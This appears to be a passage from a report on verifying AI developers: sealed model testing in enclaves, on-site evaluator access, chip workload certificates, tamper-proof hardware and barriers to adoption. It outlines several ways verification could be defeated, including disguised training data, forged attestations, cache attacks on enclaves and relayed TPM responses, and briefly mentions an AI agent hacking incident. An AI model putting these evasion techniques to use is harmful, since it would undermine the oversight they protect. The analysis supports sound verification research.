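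| Trial | Model | Questions | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, UK institute and Anthropic | GPT-2 | Five rows of public data | H100 with AMD processor, Microsoft cloud | Not measured |
| 2025, Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 from each of three public tests | Processor cores only, Amazon cloud | 2.2 times an ordinary processor, 48 times a GPU |
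| 2026, AVERI and Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unused private questions | One H100 with Intel processor, Google cloud | Not measured |
| 2026, Singapore's institute and Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Private questions | Confidential GPU, Google cloud | Not measured |

Trask and colleagues put the overhead of the 2026 system below 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA. Other measurements of confidential GPUs show that the true figure depends on the software and may be several times higher. A 25% slowdown would still matter little for a test that runs for hours.

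Model size is a more serious limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family more than a year old, and it fitted on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and would need at least 13 such GPUs. Testing the largest models will take clusters of confidential GPUs, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. The 2024 group warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal details of the model.

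### What people still had to do in 2026

In the August test, the two sides still needed legal agreements and a code review, which Trask and colleagues call the main bottleneck, as in 2024. After both trials, the people involved wished for something as simple as the browser's padlock icon. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so the model's full responses went from the enclave to AVERI.

AVERI could not inspect all of Gemini's code because rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. The approved list did not cover all of the code either. AVERI knowingly accepted these gaps in the procedure. The enclave's operating system came from Google, which publishes the source code and reference values, but outsiders cannot compile an identical copy. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report.

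OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the prompts or the responses. That is true if Google's cloud and attestation services worked as the company described. Google developed the model being tested, owned the building and took part in the checking, so AVERI still had to trust it, though for fewer things than under a contract alone. The pilot is better evidence about institutions than about security. It showed that the lawyers and security engineers of a large AI company will allow a real model to be tested this way.

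Sealed testing is available and a few organisations have activated it, but there is no public sign that anyone has relied on the results to make a decision. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Government sponsorship is also uncertain. Agent Scout (2026) reported in April that NIST and OpenMined had agreed to write specifications for such tests, but OpenMined did not mention this agreement when it announced the August pilots.

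Mithril Security, a French company, has tried to certify how a model was made instead of how it behaves. Its *AICert v1.0* uses a TPM to sign the hashes of the code, data and finished model, but the proof of concept covers only fine-tuning. The signature shows that a particular program ran on particular data. Somebody still has to check that the program and data are acceptable, as the company's *AICert tech overview* points out.

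### Staff on the developer's premises

Most outside scrutiny of the leading developers uses a simpler method, letting a few trusted people in. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

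METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

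The access was still useful because METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that it had passed that mark. No outsider could have found this gap between the two versions by questioning a model. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

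SE Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that such access could not restrain Anthropic. METR's staff have friends at AI companies and share a research centre with some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. METR's criticism of the risk report weakens the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to object, but Anthropic can still end the access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

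Contracts can also prevent evaluators from investigating the most important question. MINT Research describes a review of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the agents had done. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training.

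### Do contracts replace sealed tests?

The White House has set a timetable for contractual auditing. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

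A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the published commitments do not require an enclave. On-site access also protects the developer's weights, which never leave its machines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic took part in the 2024 enclave rehearsal, but its current arrangement relies on people it has agreed to trust. METR's question about the pace of research needed interviews and internal records, so the arrangement is not evidence that Anthropic tried sealed testing and rejected it. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an agreed calculation in an enclave could not have settled which was right.

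But on-site access makes it harder for testers to keep their questions secret. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment that Anthropic supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An institute could hardly type classified questions about weapons into a computer owned by the company it is testing. Isaac and colleagues expect sealed tests to matter most for cybersecurity and for government bodies, where protecting the tester's secrets is worth the extra effort.

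More auditing could also increase demand for sealed tests. A company can host six people from one nonprofit in its offices, but it would be reluctant to do the same for every auditor and regulator that asked. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from January 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These audits will check compliance, which will often mean reading documents, so the law alone may not lead to many sealed tests. A regulator that set its own secret exam would create demand much more directly.

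For now, evaluators mostly work under contracts where they could have used sealed environments, because contracts are quicker to arrange and let them ask why something happened. The remaining demand for sealed environments comes from testers who must keep their questions secret from the developer.

### What a rival government would need

An auditor's contract depends on a court that can enforce it and on both sides wanting to work together again, and the United States and China have neither. An American developer would treat a Chinese inspector with employee-like access as a spy, and the Chinese government would give little weight to a report that the developer could redact. A sealed test handles redaction better, because the two sides agree on what it will output before either knows the result. A host that expected to fail could still switch the server off, but it would have to do so before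 seeing the score.

The hardware is the harder problem. Trask and colleagues state that an enclave's guarantees fail if the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. The August test used Google's cloud and chips from Intel and NVIDIA. Singapore's institute could reasonably assume that these companies would not conspire against it, but a Chinese institute would have to believe that Washington had not pressured all three.

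Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on enclaves from several makers, so that each side can rely on the attestation it trusts. A forger would then have to defeat every make of chip. But breaking any one enclave would expose both the weights and the test questions. Two governments might accept this risk for a model whose weights were already public, but probably not for their most advanced models.

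Physical access to the server endangers both sides. If the developer's country hosts it, that country's engineers could use the cheap attacks of 2025 to read the questions and forge the score, and if the tester's country hosts it, the weights are at risk. But a test needs only a few servers, whereas a location scheme has to cover every exported chip, so the two governments could put the servers in a guarded building in a third country, watched by inspectors from both sides. The state with the secret questions would also want the grading to happen inside the enclave, since the model's answers might reveal the questions. AVERI's own staff could grade the answers because Google had agreed that AVERI would receive them.

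Even if the test is perfectly sealed, a developer could submit a harmless version of its model and use another in its own laboratories. Schnabl and colleagues publish the tested model's hash in a public log, so that users can check that the model answering them is the one that passed. This works for users who connect to an enclave and ask for proof. A rival government would worry more about models that the developer runs only for itself, and to rule those out it would need evidence of what the developer's other chips were doing.

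## Chips that prove what they computed

With workload certificates, an inspector could check a training run that nobody outside the company saw.

### What a chip would sign

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines how certificates could cover a whole training run. The design relies on secure boot, which makes a chip run only system software that an approving party has signed. That party is normally the chip's maker, but a treaty might give the role to a verifier.

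1. The developer loads a job and declares whether it will train a model or run one, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The approved system software watches the job and checks the declaration. In training, for example, the chips keep pooling their results to update the weights, so a block of data that plays no part in this exchange is probably not the weights.
3. The chip signs a certificate containing hashes of the code, the data and the finished model.
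4. The chip adds one to a count of its certificates, which the owner cannot reset. A developer who deleted a certificate would leave a gap in the count.
5. The verifier tests the model and data in a sealed environment, after checking that their hashes match the certificate.

The verifier can also check whether the certificates account for all of the developer's chip time. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and claims that they ran continuously for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 6.5 million, the developer has to explain the other 700,000, enough to keep about 970 chips busy all month. Breakdowns might account for some of them. This check works only if the verifier already knows how many chips the developer has.

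A developer could also wire ordinary chips, which sign nothing, into a cluster of certified ones. Baker and colleagues suggest having each certified chip check that its neighbours run the same approved software.

### What the signature leaves open

As with Mithril Security's AICert, a valid signature does not show what the signed files contain, and nobody can find out by reading them. A model's weights are billions of numbers with no readable meaning, and there is too much training data for anyone to read, even if the developer allowed it.

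Suppose an agreement forbids training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. A developer could replace each of the four DNA letters with a common English word, label the file as a collection of stories, and add a step to the training program that turns the words back into letters. The certificate would be accurate, and a scan of the file for DNA would find nothing. To catch this, the verifier would have to notice the decoding step in a long program that the developer wants to keep secret.

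Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can't assume that the data entering a cluster is the training data, or that the file leaving it is the model. The chips can generate training data themselves, and a developer can disguise forbidden weights as a harmless output. The open research problems they list include checking the code and finding the real model and data despite such tricks.

A false declaration would still be useful to a verifier, because it would commit the developer to one detailed account. If an employee later revealed the decoding step, the signed record would make it hard for the developer to call the violation an oversight.

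Another method, proof of training, checks the developer's account by repeating part of the training. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. The verifier reruns some of these intervals on a cluster that both sides trust and checks that the results are close to the saved copies. Repeating 1% of a 100,000-chip run on 1,000 trusted chips would take as long as the original run.

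Rerunning the declared training steps shows whether they lead to the declared model, but a developer might invent steps that pass this test without having trained the model that way. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which extra tests would rule that out. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a calculation correct without revealing its inputs, would be stronger evidence, but they take far too much computing at this scale.

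### A guard processor in a sealed box

All these schemes rely on the AI chip to report on itself. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed that separate hardware do this instead. The idea, known as flexHEG, came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) developed the idea more fully.

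FlexHEG would put a small "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything else, where it could see all the data and instructions going in and out. Its design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. The AI chip itself is harder to inspect because it has tens of billions of transistors and a secret design. Guarantee processors in different machines could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.

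A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both processors. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase the private key it uses to sign its statements. The parties could also have it destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside the chip.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, which would be changed through agreed firmware updates. Either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could have the power to approve an update. To keep every device current, the processor might block its AI chip if the processor went more than, for example, three months without an update.

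Such a deadline would give a lot of power to anyone who could withhold approval. If five states shared control and an update needed four signatures, any two of them could stop everyone's chips within three months by refusing to sign. Ansari reports that the designers came to think fully automatic rule-checking was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty. An owner could instead use the guarantee processor only to prove things, which would remove the threat of a shutdown but also the power to enforce rules.

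Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four places to put the new functions.

| Where | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI chip or on its circuit board | Hardest to bypass | Needs the chip designer's help and a new product |
| In a device added to existing machines, such as a new network card | Works with chips already sold | Easier to separate from the chip |
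| In the firmware of existing chips | Quick to distribute | Needs the component maker's signature |
| In software on the server's main processor | Outsiders can write it | Depends on the enclaves already in the machine |

An added device can conflict with other security features. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential mode stops other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. If a customer turned this mode on for privacy, a guarantee processor that relied on such access would lose it unless NVIDIA made an exception.

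### How much protection is enough

In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed introducing such hardware in stages, as protection improved. It distinguished three kinds of opponent by how much they would spend on an attack and how much they feared discovery. The table lists each kind with an example and the matching protection.

| Opponent | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spends little and is very afraid of discovery | New firmware on existing chips | A cloud company under its own country's law |
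| Spends heavily but wants to stay hidden | Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections | A state that wants to stay in a treaty |
| Spends heavily and doesn't mind discovery | Tamper-proof hardware | A buyer of smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors |

The physical attacks of 2025 weakened the case for relying on firmware alone, because they needed few resources. CNAS had already warned that commercial security features are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, attackers can also get past secure boot on an unprotected chip by replacing the firmware and then disturbing the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. When attacks are this cheap, a firmware scheme depends almost entirely on the owner's fear of being caught.

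Opening a tamper-evident chip leaves marks, so inspectors can check a sample instead of every chip. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips has opened 1,000 of them. If the marks are reliable, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was opened. If the owner has opened only ten, the chance is about 3%.

A few opened chips could be enough for some kinds of cheating. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a rule limited how many chips may work together, a few compromised chips could pass results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Hiding a large amount of computation takes many chips, so random inspections would enforce a limit on total computation better than a limit on cluster size.

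Tamper-proof hardware would be harder to build. O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to detect an intruder, such as a mesh of fine wires or radio waves whose reflections inside the box change if someone opens it. Another design derives the encryption key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure. Drilling a hole alters those differences, so the key can't be recovered even if the power was off. A device could also destroy the chip by igniting a thin reactive layer on the chip's surface.

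Much of this research dealt with smart cards and other small devices, whereas an AI chip uses hundreds of watts and its enclosure must let the heat out. Engineers also need to repair machines, which a sealed box prevents. False alarms could be expensive too. If the average chip ran for a century before a false alarm made it destroy itself, the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster would still lose about 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each.

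A treaty may not need hardware this strong. Ansari argues that tamper evidence should be the standard even against states, as it is in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state's laboratory could probably defeat individual chips, but doing so thousands of times without leaving traces would be much harder. Ansari sees a greater danger in a government inserting a hidden flaw at the factory, which every chip would then carry.

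Petrie and Aarne distinguish proving what has happened from promising what will happen. Tamper evidence is enough for proof, because a verifier can discard reports from any chip that someone has opened. A promise about future use depends on the owner's willingness to keep it, unless the hardware disables itself. If a state left a treaty, its tamper-evident chips would keep working. So the demand for tamper-proof chips comes mainly from schemes that restrict use, and from export controls on countries where inspectors cannot go.

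### Readiness in 2026

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. These are the ratings most relevant to verification.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Registry of AI chips | Near-term |
| Remote attestation with commercial enclaves | Near-term |
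| Attestation that could withstand a state | Requires research |
| Proof of training | Requires research |
| FlexHEG statements | Requires research |
| Metering of computation on the chip | Requires research |
| Several governments jointly approving each training run | Speculative |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least developed. A rating of "requires research" means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it only measures a chip's power use from outside.

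Two of the ratings are dated. Customers already use NVIDIA's location tool, so software location checks are no longer "near-term". Ansari rated attestation low partly because confidential GPUs could not yet work in groups. Small groups now can, but the low rating is still fair for the largest training runs.

NVIDIA's H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, but the counters are unsuitable for verification because they are meant for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. One alternative design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage allowance and fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use.

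FlexHEG projects have received little money. Two philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, gave them about $4 million in November 2024, enough to buy roughly 130 H100s. By early 2026 no flexHEG project seemed to be active, although Petrie and Aarne had wanted the hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027. At least two start-ups were working on related parts. Tamper Sec makes physical defences that fit existing servers, and Earendil is developing a way to destroy hardware when someone tampers with it. Neither has published enough for outsiders to judge how well its product would resist an attack by a state.

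Large chip companies have the engineers and money for this work, but they have had little reason to put security ahead of speed. Hardware security experts told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. One expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security. In 2025 NVIDIA had no programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws, whereas the Private Cloud Compute flaw was reported through Apple's.

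### Checks that need no new chip features

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, not all of which rely on chips. Each layer could in principle detect both false declarations and hidden computing.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Sign records of the work | Chips may be insecure, and the verifier may not trust their maker |
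| Network taps | Sample the data that chips exchange | Encryption, and the huge volume of data |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Compare physical activity with declared work | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in confidence | A state can choose loyal staff and watch them |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People can lie |
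| National intelligence | Spy on the other side | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors could be fitted to existing machines, and both sides could take some of these devices apart to look for hidden functions. But a tap on a 100-gigabyte-a-second connection would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample of the traffic. It would also need the decryption key if the chips encrypted their traffic, as NVIDIA's newest ones can. Power meters are simpler. If a developer declared light use of a chatbot while its chips drew full power, the verifier would know that the declaration was incomplete. But the verifier would miss a small secret job, because its power use would fall within the meter's margin of error.

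The three layers that depend on people need no new technology and could start sooner than the others. Large training projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. A verifier could reward whistleblowers and meet employees regularly in person, so that asking for a meeting would not give anyone away. These contributor counts overstate the protection, though, because a secret project would use a small, carefully chosen team. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed.

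They call the layers largely independent, meaning that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the rest. This is true of the technology but less so of the politics, because a government that keeps its engineers from talking to inspectors may also refuse to let the inspectors fit sensors. But the layers also strengthen each other, since tampering with chips takes people, and any of them could report it.

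Waiting for secure AI chips could be expensive too. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. They treat built-in chip features as an eventual goal that countries might reach after starting with simpler checks.

### Who would pay and who would gain

The owner of the chips would bear most of the running costs, through higher prices, cooling problems, false alarms and slower repairs. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would normally tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if a regulation required it, and that a 20% increase would need high-level political support. For a developer spending $10 billion on a data centre, a 1% increase would add $100 million.

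Unlike the more successful privacy technologies, workload certificates would mostly benefit people other than those who pay for them, such as a rival state that wants reassurance or a public that wants safer AI. Banks buy confidential computing to protect their own customers' data, and Apple paid for homomorphic encryption because it wanted users to trust its phones. SGX on PCs, which mainly protected film studios, is a closer comparison.

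Chip companies might gain more from reliable checks than their customers would. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the checks could persuade governments not to extend export controls to more countries, which would leave the companies more buyers. The checks could also help a company stop customers from using cheap gaming chips in data centres, where NVIDIA's terms forbid them. CNAS proposed that the US government use the first incentive by promising access to export markets to companies that built in specified security features, so the research would need no public money. But this only works on companies that expect to lose sales otherwise, and the promise has to outlast a change of government.

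Petrie and colleagues expected American export controls and demand for better protection of AI models to bring about flexHEG hardware. In January 2025 the controls seemed to be moving that way, with a rule that would have required strict security at some foreign data centres running American models. The Commerce Department announced in May that it was scrapping the rule.

Demand for model protection is more durable, but it covers only part of the design. A company that installs its model on a customer's machine wants an enclosure that erases the keys when somebody opens it, but it has no use for a guarantee processor that reports to a foreign government. The company also wants protection most on machines that customers own, whereas a treaty would mainly cover the developer's own training clusters.

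A treaty would create the missing demand, since each state would accept the cost at home in return for evidence about the other. But the two governments would want to see the hardware working before they signed, so somebody would have to pay to develop it without a treaty to justify the expense.

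## Which barriers were technical and which institutional

Enclaves on PCs had no paying customer, and treaty-grade chips have none now. Other technologies stalled because they were too slow or because nobody with authority insisted on them. The table compares seven cases, counting years from the first public design that worked. It treats a technology as widely available once most people in its main market could get it with little cost or effort.

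| Technology and starting date | Years to first product | Years to wide availability | Stage in 2026 | Main barrier | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, mid-1990s | Under 1 | About 20 | Relied on | Cost and bother, with no penalty for going without | Free automatic certificates, pressure from browser makers |
| TPM, 1999 | 2–4 | 17 | Activated, but outsiders rarely rely on it | No outsider asked for the check | Microsoft's rule, which only required the chip |
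| Differential privacy, 2006 | 2 | 8–10 | Relied on in some products, banned from the US census | Disputes over lost accuracy | Sponsors who could overrule objections |
| Homomorphic encryption, 2009 | 12 | 15 | Relied on for short lookups | Speed | Better algorithms, smaller tasks |
| Intel SGX, 2013 | 2 | 2 on PCs, 8 on mainstream servers | Gone from new PCs, relied on by some cloud services | Little demand from PC owners | Cloud customers, on servers only |
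| Apple's Secure Enclave, 2013 | 0 | 4 | Relied on | None once Apple had decided | Apple's control of the whole phone |
| Confidential GPUs, 2022 | 2 | 2 for single chips, not yet for large clusters | Relied on by a few companies | Slow training, little demand | Tuned software, for running models |

Of the seven technologies, only homomorphic encryption took more than about four years to get from a working design to a product. Most of the delay in adopting the others came after a product existed. The starting dates are debatable, and seven cases are too few for a meaningful average.

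### Speed and security against the owner

Speed is still a technical barrier to running large AI models under homomorphic encryption and to confidential training across many servers. For other uses, a willing customer can accept the slowdown. The slowdown hardly affects location checks, because a chip can sign a random number in a moment.

Securing a machine against its owner is also a technical barrier, and a more serious one for AI verification. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a post by an engineer who uses enclaves in production, counts more than 50 distinct attacks on them since 2017.

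A server's owner can sometimes read protected data without opening the machine. In the TDXRay attack, published in 2026, researchers reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word, even though Intel's TDX kept the prompts encrypted in memory. They did this by tracking which parts of the processor's cache, its small fast memory, the model's software used as it split the text into pieces. The same method might expose a tester's secret questions to a developer who hosts the server for a sealed test.

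Unmitigated Risk still recommends enclaves for most purposes, because an attacker who could once read everything now has to work much harder. That is sound advice for a cloud customer, whose alternative is no protection at all. But a treaty inspector who trusts a forged attestation may be worse off than one who has no attestation, because the first may have sent fewer people to look.

Investment has produced some protection against a device's owner, such as the tamper detection in iPhones. But Baker and colleagues describe the hardware security problems of AI chips as severe and unsolved, and nobody sells an enclosure that has withstood attack by a state's laboratory. Even if every government agreed to pay for one, engineers would still have to develop it.

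### Tools, skills and standards

Michaud and colleagues point out that each chip maker designed its own enclaves, and that the designs are incompatible. Programmers have written extra layers of software that let one program run on several makers' enclaves. This work requires time and salaries but no scientific advance, so the incompatibility is an institutional barrier.

The shortage of skills is an institutional barrier for the same reason. *Supporting the adoption of privacy-enhancing technologies* (2021), from the CDEI, a British government advisory body, listed a lack of expertise among the obstacles to using enclaves, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy. The leading AI developers can hire the engineers they need, but a regulator offering public-sector salaries might struggle to find people who can understand a secret training program well enough to approve it.

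A lack of standards delayed some buyers of homomorphic encryption, but attestation already has standard formats. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a compact format for publishing reference values, and one of its documents requires suppliers of certain network devices to publish them. Most manufacturers publish no reference values. Attestation still lacks an enforceable requirement to publish, which a standards body cannot impose.

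### Who keeps the reference values

Checking an attestation is the barrier that most mixes technical and institutional problems, and Bues found that organisations named it more often than any other obstacle. A signed hash is useless to a verifier who does not know what the hash should be.

No public list of correct TPM values exists for PCs and servers, twenty years after the TPM became a standard. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* gives technical and commercial reasons. A TPM combines the hashes of the programs that run at start-up into a few values, so changing one program changes the result. A company with three versions of its firmware, two of its bootloader, four of its kernel and three of its start-up files has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations for one server model, and 360 for five models. Some machines also load their components in a slightly different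 order each time they start, so identical software can produce different values.

Engineers work around this by having the machine keep a log of everything it loaded. The verifier recalculates the running values from the log and checks that they match the signed ones. It can then judge each entry separately, so a firmware update changes only one entry.

Often, though, the verifier cannot tell what an entry means. Intel explains some of its measurements only under non-disclosure agreements, and Dell records some settings in a format it has not documented. The manufacturers could publish this information, but nothing obliges them to. mjg59, a developer who worked on attestation at the software company CoreOS, writes that the variety of machines has mostly confined remote attestation to single organisations. An employer that sets up its own laptops, for example, knows what they should report.

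Enclaves should be easier to reproduce, because each contains one fixed program. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to reproduce the hashes of 115 enclave projects from their source code and failed for 91%. Only 27 projects had published both source code and a reference value. The team matched ten of those, three only after the developers supplied missing details. Signal's contact discovery service was one of the ten.

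Most of the causes Wilde and colleagues could identify were simple. Copies of one Microsoft product matched once its developers revealed the name of the folder where they had compiled it. Two others created a new security certificate during each compilation, so no two copies could be identical. The hard cases may be among the eleven projects whose developers never replied. Wilde and colleagues tested one of these for common causes, such as embedded dates and folder names, and ruled them all out.

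Only one of the 12 developers interviewed said that matching builds were a priority. At one organisation, a single employee had largely fixed the problem in five to six weeks. Another developer, who sells verifiable software, said customers lost interest when they learned what verifying it involved. A third developer said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". The 91% includes 31 academic prototypes and many products that published no code at all, so it reflects unwillingness to publish as much as technical difficulty.

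In the tests of confidential virtual machines, builds matched without help for all four projects that used AMD's SEV-SNP and had published what was needed. The only such project for Intel's TDX matched on two of its five values. One interviewee thought matching builds "virtually impossible to guarantee" for these machines, because they contain so much software. Five projects are a small sample, but they suggest that the amount of software alone does not rule out checking.

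AI verification adds a harder problem, because the company under inspection may supply the reference values and keep the training code secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026), not to be confused with the similarly named Cambridge trial, proposes attesting that secret code has a certain property without disclosing the code. The two sides would still have to agree on the property and trust the program that tests for it.

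The barrier to checking attestations is institutional for published software, because manufacturers could publish reference values for ordinary servers with the tools they have if every party wanted checking to work and paid for it. Secret training code poses a technical barrier, since nobody outside the company may read it. Location checks mostly avoid this problem because the software to verify comes from NVIDIA and is the same for many customers.

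### Buyers who benefit and authorities who insist

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has spent years encouraging organisations to use privacy technologies. On 20 February 2024 it held a workshop to find out why few of them do. It selected more than 30 applicants, including developers of the technologies and staff of companies, public bodies and law firms, and surveyed participants beforehand.

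The ICO's *Tackling barriers to privacy-enhancing technologies adoption*, published that August, found that uptake "remains low". Organisations with data to share were reluctant because the technologies brought in no immediate revenue and no regulator was pressing for them. They could not estimate what the products would cost to buy and maintain, and they worried about needing expensive teams of lawyers, accountants and engineers to make the case to their managers.

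Participants were also unsure when the law stops treating data protected in this way as personal data, and which organisation becomes legally responsible for it. Sellers promoted their products as a way to make people unidentifiable and so reduce legal duties, but many buyers needed to identify people. A hospital, for example, has to know which patient a result belongs to. One participant left the workshop more hesitant after learning how immature the market was.

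Apart from that immaturity, which is partly technical, all these barriers are institutional. The evidence is limited because the participants were volunteers and the ICO did not report how many raised each complaint or give a figure for uptake. Some participants also sold the technologies and would gain from the certification schemes and pilot funding that the workshop recommended.

Lack of information was probably not the main cause of low uptake, which persisted through several years of official guidance. CDEI called adoption "relatively nascent" in July 2021, and ICO (2022) called it low the following February. In November 2024, Comerford, Anie and Moore (2024), in *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) to unlock value from data responsibly*, still described uptake as low when they announced a tool for weighing costs and benefits.

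Shafieinejad, He and Kacsmar surveyed 22 people in Canadian industry between May 2024 and January 2025 for *Adopt a PET!*. Respondents weighed the effort of fitting a tool into existing systems, its cost, and whether it would satisfy the law. Regulation encouraged some of them. Others followed what large companies did, and one felt obliged to justify to customers any technology that big corporations had not fully adopted.

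Lisbon Council's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026) cites a much higher figure from a survey of a European marketing federation's members. In mid-2025, 92% of them used privacy technologies to comply with data protection law, but mainly older methods such as deleting names or replacing them with codes. The best recent figure for the newer technologies is still from IDC, which found that less than a fifth of organisations used confidential computing in production.

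*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main limit on governing AI through hardware is adoption rather than technical feasibility. That is right for location checks, which NVIDIA already sells, but not for workload certificates that could withstand attack by a state, since Ansari found no working prototypes of the key parts. The paper suggests subsidising the first chips with built-in checks for use in health services, farm advice and schools. These pilots would give engineers practice, but a treaty would mainly cover AI developers' large training clusters.

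Each barrier affects the three AI checks differently.

| Barrier | Type | Location checks | Sealed tests | Workload certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Technical for the largest jobs | Negligible | Small, except for the largest models | Serious for training |
| Security against the owner | Technical | Moderate against smugglers, serious against states | Serious, but a guarded neutral site would help | Serious |
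| Tools and skills | Institutional | Small | Code review takes most of the time | Serious |
| Standards | Institutional | Small while NVIDIA dominates | No common procedure | None agreed |
| Reference values | Mixed | Small | Moderate | Serious, because the code is secret |
| A buyer who benefits | Institutional | Owners want access to GPUs | Testers with secret questions | Hardly anyone without a treaty |
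| An authority to require it | Institutional | NVIDIA now, perhaps the US government soon | None so far | None so far |

### Reasons to expect slower spread

The table relies on an analogy between privacy technologies and checks on AI developers, but the two differ in who benefits. The ICO's participants were hesitant about tools that brought no immediate revenue, and a developer has even less reason to want a tool that might lead to a penalty.

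Owning the machine also gives the developer ways to cheat that a cloud company has little reason to try. mjg59 points out that a valid signature from a TPM does not prove that the TPM is in the machine under inspection. The owner can forward the verifier's request to another machine that started the approved software, and return that machine's response. Location checks limit this by timing the response. A workload certificate lacks this safeguard, so it needs a key that the verifier has already tied to a particular machine, and an inspector who knows where that machine is.

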